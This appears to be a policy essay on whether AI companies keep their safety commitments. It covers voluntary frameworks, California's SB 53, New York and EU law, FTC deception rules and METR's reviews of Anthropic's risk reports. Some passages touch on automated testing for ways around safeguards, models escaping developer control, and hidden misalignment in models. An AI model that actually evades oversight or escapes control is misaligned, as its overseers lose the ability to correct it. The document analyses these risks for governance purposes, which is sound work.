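A six-week delay shows more commitment than a signature, but Anthropic can still end it whenever it likes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It advocates legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the labs, and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

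Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards. Public goals can evidently focus a company's attention, though Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them.

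### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk, after safeguards, was above "medium". It replaced that limit in April 2025. The updated *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to release a model with "High" capabilities once the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This change may be smaller than it looks, because a capable model with good safeguards could have scored "medium" under the old rules.

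More importantly, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first check that the release would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Experts disagreed about the update, and some praised the company for publishing it at all.

A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

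At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also promises adequate safeguards during development, even before it plans to release the model. This rule probably contributed to the company's first training pause, in August 2026, because it thought Astra might have reached that level. That month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

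Both companies had also made a firmer-sounding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. With other developers, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. That promise has no exception for when competitors act carelessly, so Anthropic's present policy is hard to reconcile with it.

### Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

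In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including commitments to test their models and protect them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

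The researchers used only public evidence, so a company that protected its models well but said nothing about it would score badly. The results therefore show that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its word, but a low score doesn't prove that the company broke it.

The Future of Life Institute asked outside experts to grade eight developers in late 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+, but no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the grades depend on the experts' judgment, but it published the evidence behind the grades.

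### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that this means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a specified way, such as by helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

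A large developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

The law also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Amodei's 25% estimate would almost certainly qualify. A developer would be less likely to qualify if it assured the public that its monitoring covered every training run when its engineers knew that it did not.

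SB 53 still lets companies decide what to promise. A developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with an explanation, but it can legally replace a strict promise with a weak one.

The companies have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how it complies with California and EU rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The state may have no penalty for breaking a promise that appears only in a company's voluntary document, but it could still punish a false claim that the company was keeping the promise.

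That distinction may soon matter in a dispute over SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Because companies write their own frameworks, they can write ambiguous requirements and later argue for the interpretation that favors them.

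Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the incidents the law defines involve death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody physically. This may help explain why California sued OpenAI under older laws in November. As of early December, the attorney general does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53.

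The law also protects whistleblowers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that this protection covers employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents. Anthropic shows its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, some of whom may fall outside that group.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the state has not yet enforced it. Legislators first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They later removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

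The EU's AI Act is stricter than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers that sell such models in Europe have to assess and reduce the risks, whether or not they have promised to.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office and commit to following it. They need to publish only a summary, and only where it would help to reduce the risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

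| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code; the Act requires it to reduce the risks anyway |
| False statements | About catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Much the same | Incorrect or misleading answers to regulators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
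| Regulator can enforce from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The AI Office can demand documents from a developer, and the Commission can fine one that refuses or gives misleading answers. The Commission can also test a model and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. The California and New York laws give regulators no comparable power over a model. As of early December, the Commission had held the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

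### What the fines amount to

Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, the company took in the maximum California fine for one violation about every eight minutes.

Suppose a framework requires a developer to hold back a new model for a week, and the model would bring in $50 million a day. Complying would cost the developer $350 million in revenue, while the fine for breaking the promise is at most $1 million per violation. If a court counted one violation, the fine alone would not deter a company that cared only about money. A court could count more, but it would take 350 violations at the maximum fine to match the lost revenue.

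The EU's largest fine is three percent of a company's revenue in the previous financial year, or about eleven days of that year's sales. Basing the fine on past revenue favors companies that are growing quickly. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its level a year earlier, and at that rate of growth the largest fine would be closer to one day of current revenue.

Breaking a framework could cost a company more if somebody gets hurt. California courts can presume negligence when a company violates a safety law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, so a victim might use a breach of SB 53 to support an ordinary damages claim. Companies would like obeying a safety law to protect them from such claims, and OpenAI supported an Illinois bill along those lines. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses Amodei's opposing view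 that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability".

### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a broken promise even if no AI law covers it, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the agency's policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

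Snapchat told users that their messages would disappear, but recipients had several easy ways to save them. The company settled with the FTC in 2014, agreeing to 20 years of outside privacy monitoring but paying no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5, but it can seek large penalties if the company then violates an order, as it did with Facebook in 2019.

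An AI developer that falsely claimed to test every model before release would be in a similar position to Snapchat. Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause is a harder case, because the company announced the change and no one has shown that it broke the promise before withdrawing it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise influenced customers. A business that chose Claude for Anthropic's safety record might say it was influenced, but most people who would die in a catastrophe have never been Anthropic's customers.

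On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) linked the investigation to growing concern that AI could pose serious risks to people. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the FTC opened the investigation in the summer and also planned to ask METR, the nonprofit evaluator, for information. Neither CBS nor ABC News specified the conduct under investigation. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by October 15 the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

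The documents could matter more than any early penalty because they would let the FTC compare the companies' public statements with their staff's internal communications. The same kind of comparison hurt both the tobacco companies and Meta.

### The White House accord

The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, outside audits and board supervision.

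The accord described in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) has no legal force, so "morally binding" is a generous term. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to turn the commitments into regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

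The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before they know what those standards are. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord, but if it claims to have passed an audit that never happened, the FTC could treat the claim as deception.

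### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work for Anthropic is the best evidence so far on what an outside reviewer can achieve without legal power. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response, so the criticism seems to have changed what Anthropic told the public.

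Anthropic argued at greater length in its August report that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all their behavior. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

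Relying on that for reassurance is worrying, because Anthropic is developing more capable models, and each one weakens the part of the argument that METR found most convincing.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or cut any passage, though it cut nothing, and METR says the company's comments did not change the review's conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such harsh criticism appear. But readers would learn much less from a favorable review if they knew the company could have suppressed an unfavorable one.

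METR had better terms for its next review, on November 5. Anthropic gave it extensive private data and could remove only confidential information, and METR could tell readers whether anything important was missing. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it based that decision on its expectations of future models. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of its scaling policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, whatever METR concludes.
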